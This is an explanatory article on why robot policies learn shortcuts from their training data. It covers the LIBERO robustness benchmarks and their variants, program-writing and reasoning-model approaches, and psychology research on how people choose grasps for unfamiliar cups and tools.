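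The argument about simple patterns is that a network learns them first. It can detect the colour of a table almost directly from the pixels, but to find a handle it must first combine edges into curves and curves into a loop. Suppose the toy policy needs 20 updates before it can detect handles. By then the table cue alone has removed 98% of the error. The slope for a depends on the remaining error, so it is only about 2% of what it would have been at the start, and there is little error left for the handle cue to reduce.

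If even one recording in ten has the tables swapped, the table no longer predicts the movement perfectly, and a = 1 with b = 0 becomes the only setting with no error. Training eventually reaches that setting, but in the toy policy the last part of the correction is nearly thirty times as slow as the initial learning. If training stops early, or if fewer than one recording in ten has the tables swapped, the policy may still mostly follow the table.

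This is a linear model with hand-picked cues, while a real network forms its own, and nobody can predict how large each will be. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the slope argument, also for a linear model, as a hypothesis about why robots often follow what they see and ignore what they are told. In the robot data studied in the paper, the pictures differ much more between sets of recordings than the wording of the instructions does.

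### Shortcuts in robot data

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot recordings, which many groups made separately in their own surroundings. Three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, and each consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one group's recordings, and the can task occurred only in another's.

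Xing and colleagues divide everything that varies in the recordings into task-relevant factors, such as the instruction and the object's position, which should affect the movement, and task-irrelevant factors, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background, which should not. A policy can learn a shortcut whenever relevant and irrelevant factors vary together in the training data.

Pooling data from several groups can link an irrelevant cue to a relevant one, even if each group is careful. Two laboratories might each record mug lifts in which the direction of the handle (relevant) is unrelated to the colour of the table (irrelevant). But if the laboratories have no table colours or handle directions in common, the table's colour identifies the laboratory, which narrows down where the handle will point.

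Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the link with normalised mutual information, which combines two standard quantities. The entropy of a factor, H, is how uncertain its value is, in bits. It is 0 if the factor has only one value, 1 if it has two equally likely values, 2 if it has four and 3 if it has eight. The mutual information of two factors, I, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, also in bits. For a relevant factor u and an irrelevant factor v, the normalised mutual information is 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). It is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other.

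For two equally large sub-datasets with no values in common, this becomes very simple. Seeing the table identifies the laboratory, which is worth exactly 1 bit. It gives no further information about the handle, because the two are unrelated within each laboratory, so I = 1. The uncertainty about the handle is 1 bit for which laboratory it is, plus the average of the uncertainties inside the two laboratories. The same goes for the table. If C is the sum of all four entropies inside the laboratories (handle and table in each), then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and the normalised mutual information is

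2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

In the worst case, each laboratory has one handle direction and one table. All four entropies are 0, so C = 0 and the result is 4/4 = 1. The table then predicts the handle's direction perfectly, so a policy can determine the direction without using visual information from the mug. If each laboratory instead has four equally likely directions and four equally likely tables, each entropy is 2 bits, C = 8, and the result is 4/12 = 1/3.

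The fall from 1 to 1/3 is easy to overinterpret, because the table provides 1 bit of information in both cases. If one laboratory's four directions are all on the right and the other's are all on the left, a policy can still choose the correct side from the table alone. Because directions vary within each laboratory, it just can't determine the exact angle that way. To break the link between table and direction, the laboratories need to have some directions in common.

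Xing and colleagues have a second formula for sub-datasets that overlap. It uses K, the sum over the four factors of the fraction of each laboratory's recordings whose value for that factor also appears in the other laboratory, so K lies between 0 and 4. The normalised mutual information is supposed to be at most (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K). With C = 8 and K = 2, the limit is 2/10 = 0.2, and with complete overlap it is zero.

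The second formula can fail if the laboratories use the shared values unequally. Suppose both have dark and pale tables and handles on both sides, so K = 4 and the limit is zero. But one laboratory uses dark tables 90% of the time and right-hand handles 90% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Guessing "right" for a dark table and "left" for a pale one would be correct in 82% of all the recordings. A few recordings on the other laboratory's table would therefore not remove the link.

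The real collection is fragmented. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. The pictures within each sub-dataset are also far less varied than those in the collections used to train vision models.

### Testing the explanation on robots

Xing and colleagues first tested this in simulation, with a robot arm that had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction were the relevant factors, and the camera's viewpoint was the irrelevant one. Each of the two sub-datasets paired its own set of bowl positions with its own range of viewpoints. The test swapped these pairings, so a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach to the wrong place.

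They trained three kinds of policy this way: a diffusion policy that receives no instructions, and two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. MiniVLA was small and learned only from the test data, while π₀, from Physical Intelligence, had already trained on a large amount of robot data. All three could end up relying entirely on the shortcut, with no successes on the swapped pairings. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, weakened the shortcut and led to some successes. Varying the bowl's position more had the same effect on the two vision-language-action models but not on the diffusion policy, perhaps because it had no instructions to indicate what mattered.

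A policy usually stopped using the shortcut before it could do the task. In between, it no longer reached for the wrong place but still failed to move the bowl. Counting only successes would miss this progress. The researchers chose viewpoints near where behaviour shifted, so the results are better evidence of which changes help than of how much they would help elsewhere.

For a small test on a real robot arm, one camera recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and another camera, at a different angle, recorded 20 of putting a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table every time. After further training on these recordings, π₀ had to follow each instruction using the view from the camera that had recorded the other task, with ten trials per condition. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if it was unclear,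 and 0 if the robot tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The result with the third object is striking because the shortcut disappeared even though the robot still had no recordings of the tissue bag from the snack bag's camera, or the reverse. Before the change, the viewpoint completely determined the task, and the normalised mutual information between the two was 1. If each camera's recordings were then split evenly between its own bag and the third object, it fell to 0.4, which is still well above zero. A plausible reason the shortcut disappeared is that the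 robot now needed the instruction to tell two tasks apart at each viewpoint, and having learned to use it there, could also use it for the swapped bags.

Some of the improvement may come from having more recordings, since 40 is very few and Xing and colleagues do not report a test that added the same number of demonstrations using the original two objects. But more recordings of those objects would have left the viewpoint as reliable a cue as before, so the added quantity seems unlikely to explain a shortcut score of zero. In a separate test with a banana and a watermelon, Xing and colleagues used software to swap the objects between recorded scenes, which cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25 without new demonstrations.

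### When more variety makes things worse

Adding variety to the training data can make a model generalize worse. In one simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten, and MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero because each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint.

The extra viewpoints made viewpoint a better clue to the task. When ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, seeing the viewpoint narrows the possible tasks from ten to five. In the formula, C is then about 4.6 bits, and the normalised mutual information is 4/8.6, or about 0.46. When each task has its own viewpoint, there are five times as many viewpoints, but each one identifies the task, so the value rises to 1.

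A policy trained to grasp cups could easily learn the wrong cue. Suppose a laboratory records ten mugs, each on a different tablecloth for variety. The policy could then learn which movement goes with each tablecloth. Recording every mug on each of five tablecloths would be less varied but much better. That takes 50 combinations instead of ten, though, so it's tempting to skip the extra work. Some of the real sub-datasets have the same flaw. In one, people's activity in the background happened to change at the same times as the robot's task.

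Xing and colleagues mostly measured variety in irrelevant things, such as backgrounds. They could not precisely measure variety in where the objects stood or in the ways a robot could grasp them, and they did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the whole collection. So their work explains well how a policy might learn to use the tablecloth as a cue, but it is less useful for estimating how many rim grasps a set of recordings would need.

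### The white mug

MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* gives an example of a shortcut in which someone teaches a robot to pick up a mug but demonstrates only with a white one. The robot might learn that all mugs are white and then fail on a red, blue or brown one. The researcher Andi Peng explains there that she wants to demonstrate with one mug, not 30,000, and have the robot learn that the colour is unimportant.

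If every mug is white, the white patch in each picture is wherever the mug is. "Go to the white patch" is therefore correct every time, and it is much easier to learn than "go to the open container with a loop on its side". The patch's position goes together with the movement, even though the colour itself never changes between recordings and so has zero mutual information with the movement. Handles work the same way. The handle's position in the picture predicts exactly where the gripper should close, although the presence of a handle predicts nothing because every mug has one.

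*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) is the research behind the example. In the paper's version, the factory trained the robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and the new owner has a glass one. After the robot fails, the owner demonstrates the task once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, that would have made the policy move as the owner did. The owner sees the result and indicates whether the changed feature should matter. If it shouldn't, the program makes many copies of the demonstration, varying the mug's material but keeping the movements the same, and retrains the policy on them.

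Asking the owner makes sense because the answer isn't in the data. One person may want any mug, whatever its material, while another may see the glass one as a different sort of thing and not want the robot to bring it. In tests with real people and three simulated tasks, Peng and colleagues found that the method helped users identify irrelevant features more accurately and required fewer demonstrations. They had not yet tried it on a physical robot.

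This works for colour because the right movement stays the same, so a recording of a white mug can be recoloured blue and still be correct for a blue mug. It doesn't work for a missing handle, because the movement has to change too. If a program erased the handle from the picture and kept the movement, the result would show a gripper closing on air beside a cup, which is the mistake the robot should avoid. If asked whether the handle matters, an owner would have to say yes, but the robot would still need to get the movement for a rim grasp from another source.

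## What happens when a trained robot's scene is changed?

Researchers can look for shortcuts on a much larger scale in simulation, where moving a mug or turning a camera takes a few lines of code and a computer can run thousands of trials. Much of this work starts from one benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems.

### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023, has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most papers report results on 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Developers usually fine-tune an already trained model, which means training it further on the demonstrations. The model then attempts each task 50 times, and the simulator checks whether the objects end up where they should. Recent models have average success rates well above 90%.

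As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the test tasks have the same instructions, rooms, objects and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy could therefore score well by repeating a movement from the demonstrations, almost regardless of what the camera shows.

### Moving the objects and changing the task

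Zhou and colleagues built a harder version of the test, called LIBERO-PRO, with five kinds of change. They tried it on three vision-language-action models that had already learned the LIBERO tasks: the openly available OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π₀ and π₀.₅. Each model made 50 attempts at each task. The table gives averages over the four suites, calculated from the published leaderboard scores that Singh and Kanjilal (2026) reproduce in *RageVLA*.

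| What changes | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings, such as a different table | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions, with objects swapping places | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task itself, in a familiar scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

π₀.₅ did best with moved objects on the Goal suite, where it succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two models in none. On the other suites it managed between 8% and 20%.

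The old movement still works in the first two rows, so success there doesn't show that a model can adapt to a changed scene. An overall score doesn't separate these cases from those that need a new movement. OpenVLA averaged 52% across the whole table, but it never succeeded when objects had swapped places or the task was new.

Zhou and colleagues also describe what the arm did in some of the failures. One training task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they took the bottle away, the arm still went to its usual place and closed its gripper on air, much like the robot in the cup example. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm moved almost exactly as before. In another scene, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for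 both. Zhou and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often each failure happened.

None of the five changes requires a new grip. A mug of a different size or color still has its handle, so LIBERO-PRO mostly tests whether the robot reaches for the right object in its current position, which is easier than the task in the cup example.

### How far an object can move

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object progressively farther from its original position. OpenVLA and π₀ failed completely once the shift passed 0.2 of the benchmark's units, while π₀.₅ sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal calculated from the benchmark's files that these distances are 14 cm and 28 cm.

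The researchers then ran π₀.₅ themselves, with 200 attempts at each distance. When the object was shifted along one side of the table, the robot succeeded in 91% of attempts at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. It never succeeded at 35 cm, but the object was out of the arm's reach in half of those attempts.

### A fault in the new-task test

The zero scores on new tasks are less reliable than the zero scores on moved objects. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Many programs for running the test pass that old instruction to the robot. The robot is then told, for example, to fetch the soup but scored on whether it fetched the sauce, so it would fail even if it followed its instruction perfectly.

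An independent re-test of π₀.₅ found that it succeeded in 4% of the new tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the correct one. On the Spatial suite, it succeeded in 53% with the correct instruction. Singh and Kanjilal took these figures from an online discussion thread without repeating the runs, and they could not determine which published scores the fault affects. Still, 26% is probably a better estimate than 1%. The fault doesn't affect the position test, because the original instruction is correct there. The re-test's 27% on that test was close to the published 21%.

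### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a larger set of 10,030 variations on the same tasks. They changed seven things: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the objects' layout, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, and the amount of noise in the images. They first measured the effect of each kind of change on ten models, some of which were variants of one another.

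Across the ten models, changing the camera position lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered it by 60. Image noise lowered it by 40 points, changes to lighting and layout by about 30 each, rewording the instruction by 25, and a new background by 23. π₀'s success rate fell from 94% to 16% when the camera moved and to 7% when the arm started in a different pose. Some of the camera changes included turning the camera by as little as 2 to 10 degrees, which a person watching the video might hardly notice.

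Scores varied widely between models, partly because some had a second camera on the robot's wrist. After the main camera moved, a model called OpenVLA-OFT scored 60% with the wrist camera, compared with 17% for a version without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera's picture, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The wrist camera shows the gripper and the object close up, and its view changes little when someone moves a lamp or the main camera.

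In the layout tests, several models did almost as well as before when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the table, so these models could ignore clutter. But they did much worse when the researchers moved the target object.

Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm, apparently because the robot was largely ignoring it. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the Object suite. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. This is firmer evidence than LIBERO-PRO's new-task scores, because here the robot did receive the new instruction.

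Two changes made together reduced the robot's performance by more than expected from their separate effects. A score from testing one change at a time is therefore likely to overestimate how well the robot would do in a real kitchen, where the light, the camera angle and the position of the mug may all differ from the training recordings.

### Scores on LIBERO-Plus in 2026

Training on the same kinds of change helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 68% to 80%. Success with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

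Some 2026 models do as well without such practice. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 97% on LIBERO and 80% on LIBERO-Plus with no additional training, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99% and 82.5% for a single model. Both models score about 17 points lower on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, compared with 27 points lower for OpenVLA-OFT in 2025.

The gap is smaller still in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), which reports 93.7% on LIBERO-Plus and at least 98% on LIBERO. Without preliminary training on robot data, but with the same amount of later training, the model scored 94.7% on LIBERO and only 57.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The preliminary training therefore made a difference of more than 36 points when the scenes were changed, but only a few points on the standard test.

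Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π₀.₅, but *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists π₀.₅ at 65.0% on the same benchmark. The gap of about 20 points between the two π₀.₅ scores probably reflects different training or test settings.

### Three ways to a better LIBERO-PRO score

Progress on LIBERO-PRO has come by more varied routes.

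Singh and Kanjilal's program creates new demonstrations from recorded ones by moving and turning the object, while keeping the gripper's path fixed relative to it. If a mug turns by 90 degrees, the approach to its handle turns by 90 degrees too. The simulator replays each new demonstration, and the program keeps only those that succeed, which gave about 133,000 for training. A separate part of the system estimates each object's position and passes the list to the policy.

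The resulting policy, RageVLA, scored 72% on LIBERO-PRO overall, against 53% for π₀.₅, with less than a tenth as many parameters. Singh and Kanjilal trained it with randomly placed objects, which is a kind of change the benchmark tests, though they did not use the benchmark's own layouts. They did not vary colours or textures, and the policy handled those changes poorly. With altered objects on the Long suite, it succeeded in 45% of attempts, against 92% for π₀.₅. In the cup example, this method would teach a robot to find the handle whichever way it points, but the robot would still grasp the cup only by the handle.

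Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text, to control the simulated arm without demonstrations. It learned by trial and error, practising only on ordinary LIBERO tasks, and received a reward only when it completed one. Before each movement, the model looks at the camera images and works out in writing where the gripper should go. Its standard score was 74%, well below π₀.₅'s 97%, but it lost only about 17 points when objects moved or the task changed. The written reasoning seems to matter a good deal, since the standard score fell to 22% when the researchers set the model to reason briefly. Tang and colleagues compare its 57% on new tasks with less than 1% for π₀.₅, but that π₀.₅ score is the doubtful leaderboard figure, and 26% makes a fairer comparison.

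The highest score comes from *ASPIRE*, by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in which a language model writes code that calls ready-made tools for finding objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. The model runs the code, inspects what went wrong and revises it. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system scored 99% across 80 tasks with moved objects or new goals.

| System | Average success with moved objects or a new task | Practice with such changes |
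|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 11% on the leaderboard, about 26% in the re-test | None |
| RageVLA | 55% | Random rearrangements of the training scenes |
| Tang and colleagues' model | 57% | None |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | Practice on each changed task, in other layouts |

The last row differs from the others because its 99% measures how well a strong model does on a changed task after practicing on it. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) explains that, in the original experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the suites, ASPIRE wrote a separate program for each changed task, debugged it on 15 layouts of that task, and was then tested on 50 other layouts. When the same model wrote programs for the Long suite without any debugging on those tasks, using only what it had learned from 90 other tasks, it succeeded 31% of the time.

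Even so, ASPIRE has produced something close to switching from the handle to the rim. One task is to push a plate to the front of a stove, and the changed layout puts a bowl in front of the plate and a box in its path. Claude Opus 4.6's program pushed but never moved the plate. Claude Opus 5.5's program cleared away the bowl and the box first and succeeded in 84% of trials. GPT-6 Astra's program lifted the plate over the clutter instead of pushing it, which worked 62% of the time.

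### Have the models memorised their training?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorisation. Their evidence shows that the standard test can't distinguish a memorised movement from a more general skill, but it leaves open whether the models have memorised movements. The term "memorisation" also covers two different faults.

One possibility is that the robot replays a stored movement whatever the camera shows. That would fit an arm that closes on the empty spot where a bottle used to stand, and the lookup-table behaviour that He and colleagues found in small diffusion policies. But it doesn't fit π₀.₅ very well. Training positions hardly varied, so an arm that only replayed a movement would close about 7 cm away from an object that had shifted by 7 cm. π₀.₅ still succeeded 91% of the time at that distance, so it must have used the object's position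 to some extent, though its adjustments failed as the distance grew.

The other fault is shortcut learning, in which the policy uses the scene to decide which task to do. If a scene always came with the same task in training, the policy can ignore the instruction. The robot then still does that task in that scene when the instruction is blank or asks for something else. The policy can learn this shortcut without memorizing particular movements.

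Failure rates alone can't show which of these explanations is right. A more direct test is to change one input and see whether the robot's movement changes too. Singh and Kanjilal swapped the positions in RageVLA's list of objects but left the camera images correct. Success in the original layouts, where a replayed movement should work best, fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was clearly using the positions it received. A similar test on π₀.₅ would be more informative than another low score.

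The results are also little guide to what a model could do before it was fine-tuned. The versions of OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ in these tests had all been trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, with 50 nearly identical layouts per task, which may have taught them to ignore information they would otherwise have used. The comparison in *ZERITH V2.5* shows that earlier training on other robot data can greatly affect how well a model handles changed scenes. Similarly, *CaPtain* (2026) reports that most models fine-tuned on LIBERO keep between 20% and 87% of their standard success on LIBERO-Plus, while its own program-writing model, which was given no LIBERO demonstrations, kept 90% on a sample of 700 cases.

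A different version of π₀.₅, trained on a large collection of real-robot recordings called DROID, was also tested on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Tang and colleagues report that it succeeded in 28% of attempts, and their own model in 37%. A 28% success rate is too low to be much use in a kitchen, but a robot that only replayed old movements would be unlikely to reach it in a new simulator.

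### A check on a real robot

Tang and colleagues also tested their model on a real two-armed robot. One task was to lift each of ten different objects by 10 cm. The other was to push three blocks into a straight row with a set square. The model had trained on both tasks in simulation with a different two-armed robot, but it had never controlled this one or trained on real-world data. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%), compared with 75% in simulation. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

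Before any robot training, the same model succeeded in none of the 30 trials. After training on LIBERO alone, it succeeded in 7, so practice on those few simulated scenes taught it something that carried over to real objects. Policies trained on LIBERO's demonstrations might not do the same, because Tang and colleagues' model learned by trial and error and began with much more general knowledge. The best real-world comparison for a model that learned from broad data is still Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot also did far better after broader preliminary training.

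## How do people pick up a cup they have never seen?

People hardly ever fail to lift an unfamiliar cup in a café or someone else's kitchen. Psychologists have studied how people choose where to hold an object, but mostly with spoons, rods and tools rather than cups.

### What an object offers to a hand

In the 1970s the psychologist James Gibson proposed that people see what they could do with an object as directly as they see its shape and colour. He called these possibilities for action affordances. They depend on the body as well as the object. An adult can grip a wide mug around its body with one hand, but a toddler can't, and neither can a gripper that opens only 8 cm. Affordances also go beyond an object's intended use. *Cognition, Action, and Object Manipulation* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2012), a review of research on grasping, gives the example of a camera, which can be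 used to take pictures or to dig for water in the desert. If Gibson was right, a person looking at a cup without a handle doesn't have to work out where else to hold it, because they could see on every earlier cup that the rim and the body could be gripped too.

Tucker and Ellis (1998), in *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, tested whether seeing an object prepares people to act on it even when they don't intend to pick it up. Participants saw pictures of objects and pressed a key with one hand if the object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. The handle pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task, but people still answered faster when it was on the same side as the hand they had to use. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the actions a person could perform on it.

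The effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 people and estimated an effect size of 0.106, or about 10 milliseconds. The effect may also come from the handle's position rather than its use for grasping. People respond faster with the hand nearer to whatever they are looking at, even a plain shape, and a handle sticks out to one side. In one experiment with silhouettes of teapots, people were faster on the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle, even though people pick up teapots by the handle.

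Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, tried to separate the two explanations by centring each picture so that the handle stuck out less. When 68 people looked straight at the objects, they took an average of 623 milliseconds to press a key, whichever way the handle pointed. Another 68 people, who looked at a spot above or below the object, were about 13 milliseconds faster with the hand on the handle's side, but only when the object was in the lower half of their view, where people do most of their handling. That might be a real affordance effect, but Warman and colleagues don't claim to have settled it, and such a small difference in key-press times is weak evidence that seeing a handle draws the hand to it.

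### Reaching around for the handle

Experiments in which people pick things up are more informative. Creem and Proffitt (2001), in *Grasping objects by their handles*, put familiar objects in front of people with the handles pointing away. People usually reached around for the handle, as they would to use the object, even though taking the near end would have been easiest. They did this less often when they were also doing a task that involved the meanings of words, but a task that involved imagining shapes in space had no such effect.

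The word task might simply have been more distracting, so Creem and Proffitt also tried both tasks while people made movements that required no knowledge of objects. This time the spatial task interfered and the word task didn't. A third experiment, which compared several word tasks, suggested that people need to retrieve what they know about an object to grasp it appropriately.

Reaching for a handle that points away therefore seems to depend on knowledge, and a reflex triggered by the handle would not explain the results. People occupied with the word task could still pick up the objects, but held them in ways less suitable for use. This suggests that people have a basic ability to get hold of things, and that knowledge of objects adds the functional grasp, which is chosen for how the object will be used. The robot in the cup example has learned the functional grasp without the basic ability.

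### Choosing a grip for the next step

Rosenbaum got the idea for another set of experiments in a restaurant, where he noticed a waiter picking up upside-down glasses with his thumb pointing down. The grip looked awkward, but once the waiter had turned a glass over to fill it, his hand was in a comfortable position.

Rosenbaum tested this in 1990 with a wooden rod lying across two supports. Participants had to stand the rod on whichever end the experimenter named. They all gripped it palm down to stand it on its right end and palm up to stand it on its left, so the thumb finished on top either way. When the rod started upright and they had to lay it down, most of them began with the thumb-down grip that they had avoided finishing in. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the end-state comfort effect.

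The real reason may be control rather than comfort. In a later experiment, people turned a disk by its handle to line up a marker with a target, and nearly everyone started with the hand in an awkward position so that it would finish in a comfortable one. The researchers then added a bolt that stopped the disk in the right place, so that a rough flick was enough. With the bolt in place, half the participants started comfortably and finished awkwardly. People seem to want the hand near the middle of its range when they need the most control.

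A person may hold the same cup differently to drink from it, turn it over or put it on a high shelf. Pictures of the cup don't show how the grip should change with the purpose, and neither do recorded demonstrations that all end with the cup on the same shelf.

But people don't plan every grip afresh. When participants moved a bathroom plunger to another shelf and then back, they gripped it near the same place both times, although a new plan would have put the hand somewhere else. They did this even when stepping up or down between the moves forced them into a very different posture. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that remembering a grip saves the effort of planning one. This slightly resembles the lookup-table behaviour that He and colleagues found in small diffusion policies, but people remembered a place on the object and worked out a new movement to reach it.

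Planning of this kind takes years to develop. In *The End-State Comfort Effect in 3- to 8-Year-Old Children*, Knudsen, Henning and colleagues (2012) asked 16 children of each age to turn an upside-down glass upright and to turn over a bar and put it in a hole. Both tasks called for the waiter's grip. Ten of the three-year-olds used it for the glass but only two used it for the bar, so most of those who could plan for the familiar object evidently couldn't do the same for the new one. Knudsen and colleagues think the younger children did better with the glass because they had handled so many glasses. By the age of five, about four in five children used the grip for either object, and all 20 adults did. The ages are uncertain, since in an earlier study only 35% of five- and six-year-olds used the grip with a glass, though those children were sitting down and also had to pour water.

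### Stored movements or mechanical reasoning?

Researchers disagree about what knowledge lets adults handle tools so well. One view is that the brain stores the usual way of handling each familiar tool, so that seeing a hammer brings back the grip and the swing. Osiurak (2013) disputes this in *Apraxia of tool use is not a matter of affordances*. He and his colleagues think that people mostly work out what to do from the object's physical properties, combining general principles such as rigidity and leverage with what they can see and feel. They call this technical reasoning. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* gives the example of realising that a flathead screwdriver would also make a good pry bar.

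A person using technical reasoning might infer that a pinch at the cup's rim will hold because the wall is stiff and the rim is thin. This is close to Rule B, which is to grasp any narrow, strong part, while a stored movement for mugs is more like Rule A, which is to always grasp the handle.

Much of the evidence comes from people with apraxia of tool use, a difficulty in using familiar tools that can follow damage to the left side of the brain. Osiurak and Massen (2014), in *The cognitive and neural bases of human tool use*, describe patients who light a candle correctly and then put it to their mouths to smoke it. Such patients could have lost their stored movements for using tools, or they could be retrieving the wrong ones. If that were the whole problem, they should do as well as anyone else with a completely new tool, because nobody has a stored movement for it.

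In a commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory*, Osiurak and colleagues point out that patients who struggle to use a hammer also tend to struggle to get an object out of a box with an unfamiliar tool. Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues (2014) reviewed 36 papers in *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* and found signs of the same link. They conclude that losing mechanical knowledge is critical to tool use disorders.

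The link is suggestive, but it could also result from anatomy. Strokes usually damage large areas, so two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring parts of the brain will often fail together. *The neural basis of human tool use* uses this argument to explain why patients with tool problems often have trouble copying gestures, and the same argument could apply to mechanical puzzles. Reasoning from shape also has limits, since nobody could work out how to use a phone from its rigidity and leverage. Some researchers now combine the two views. *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*, for instance, presents a model in which stored knowledge supplies an expectation about what a tool is for, and reasoning links that expectation to particular movements.

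Knowing facts about objects is also different from being able to use them. According to *Is There Really a Loss of Agency in Patients With Apraxia*, patients can lose the ability to match pictures of related objects and still use familiar tools, or the reverse. This seems to conflict with Creem and Proffitt, who found that people needed such knowledge to choose the handle. The results may differ because Creem and Proffitt's participants only had to pick the objects up, which they could do by either end, so only knowledge of the object's use gave them a reason to choose the handle. Someone driving in a nail also has mechanical reasons to hold the hammer by its handle.

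A handleless cup would not be a good test of the two theories, because most adults have lifted thousands of glasses, bowls and jars, and the stored grip for any of these would probably work. To show that someone had reasoned their way to a grip, an experiment would need a much less familiar object.

### When the first grip is wrong

People's first guesses don't have to be very good. In 1899 the psychologist Robert Woodworth showed that when people reach for something they are looking at, the hand moves quickly most of the way, then more slowly as it gets close to the target. The fast movement can be a few centimetres off without spoiling the grasp, because the person is still watching and can correct it.

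Some properties of an object only become clear on contact. Fleming, Klatzky and Behrmann (2002) note that people may judge an object's weight and texture by eye or from memory, and can spill the milk or drop the plate when the object surprises them. But touch often prevents such accidents. In the 1980s the physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that when an object starts to slip, people tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second, before they have time to decide to. A person who misjudges how slippery a new cup is may therefore never notice the mistake.

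The mug-grasping policy in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* had no such help, because it used no further visual input after choosing a grasp. Some robots do detect a failed grasp by touch and try again. Even for people, a quick correction only helps if the hand is in roughly the right place. If the fingers have closed beside the cup, tightening them is no use, and the person has to think of another grip.

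### Getting stuck on the usual use

People sometimes fail to see a new use for an object because they know its usual one, a difficulty called functional fixedness. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated it in a study published in English in 1945. He asked people to fix candles to a door using objects on a table, including tacks and small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. Everyone solved the problem when the boxes were empty, but fewer than half did when the boxes held the candles and tacks, apparently because people then saw them only as containers.

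Young children can be less prone to fixating on an object's usual use. In 2000 Tim German and Margaret Defeyter asked children to help a toy bear reach a high shelf with some blocks and a box. The blocks were not tall enough without the box underneath. Six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of using the box as a base if they had first seen it used as a container. Five-year-olds were equally quick either way, perhaps because they had a less fixed idea of what a box is for.

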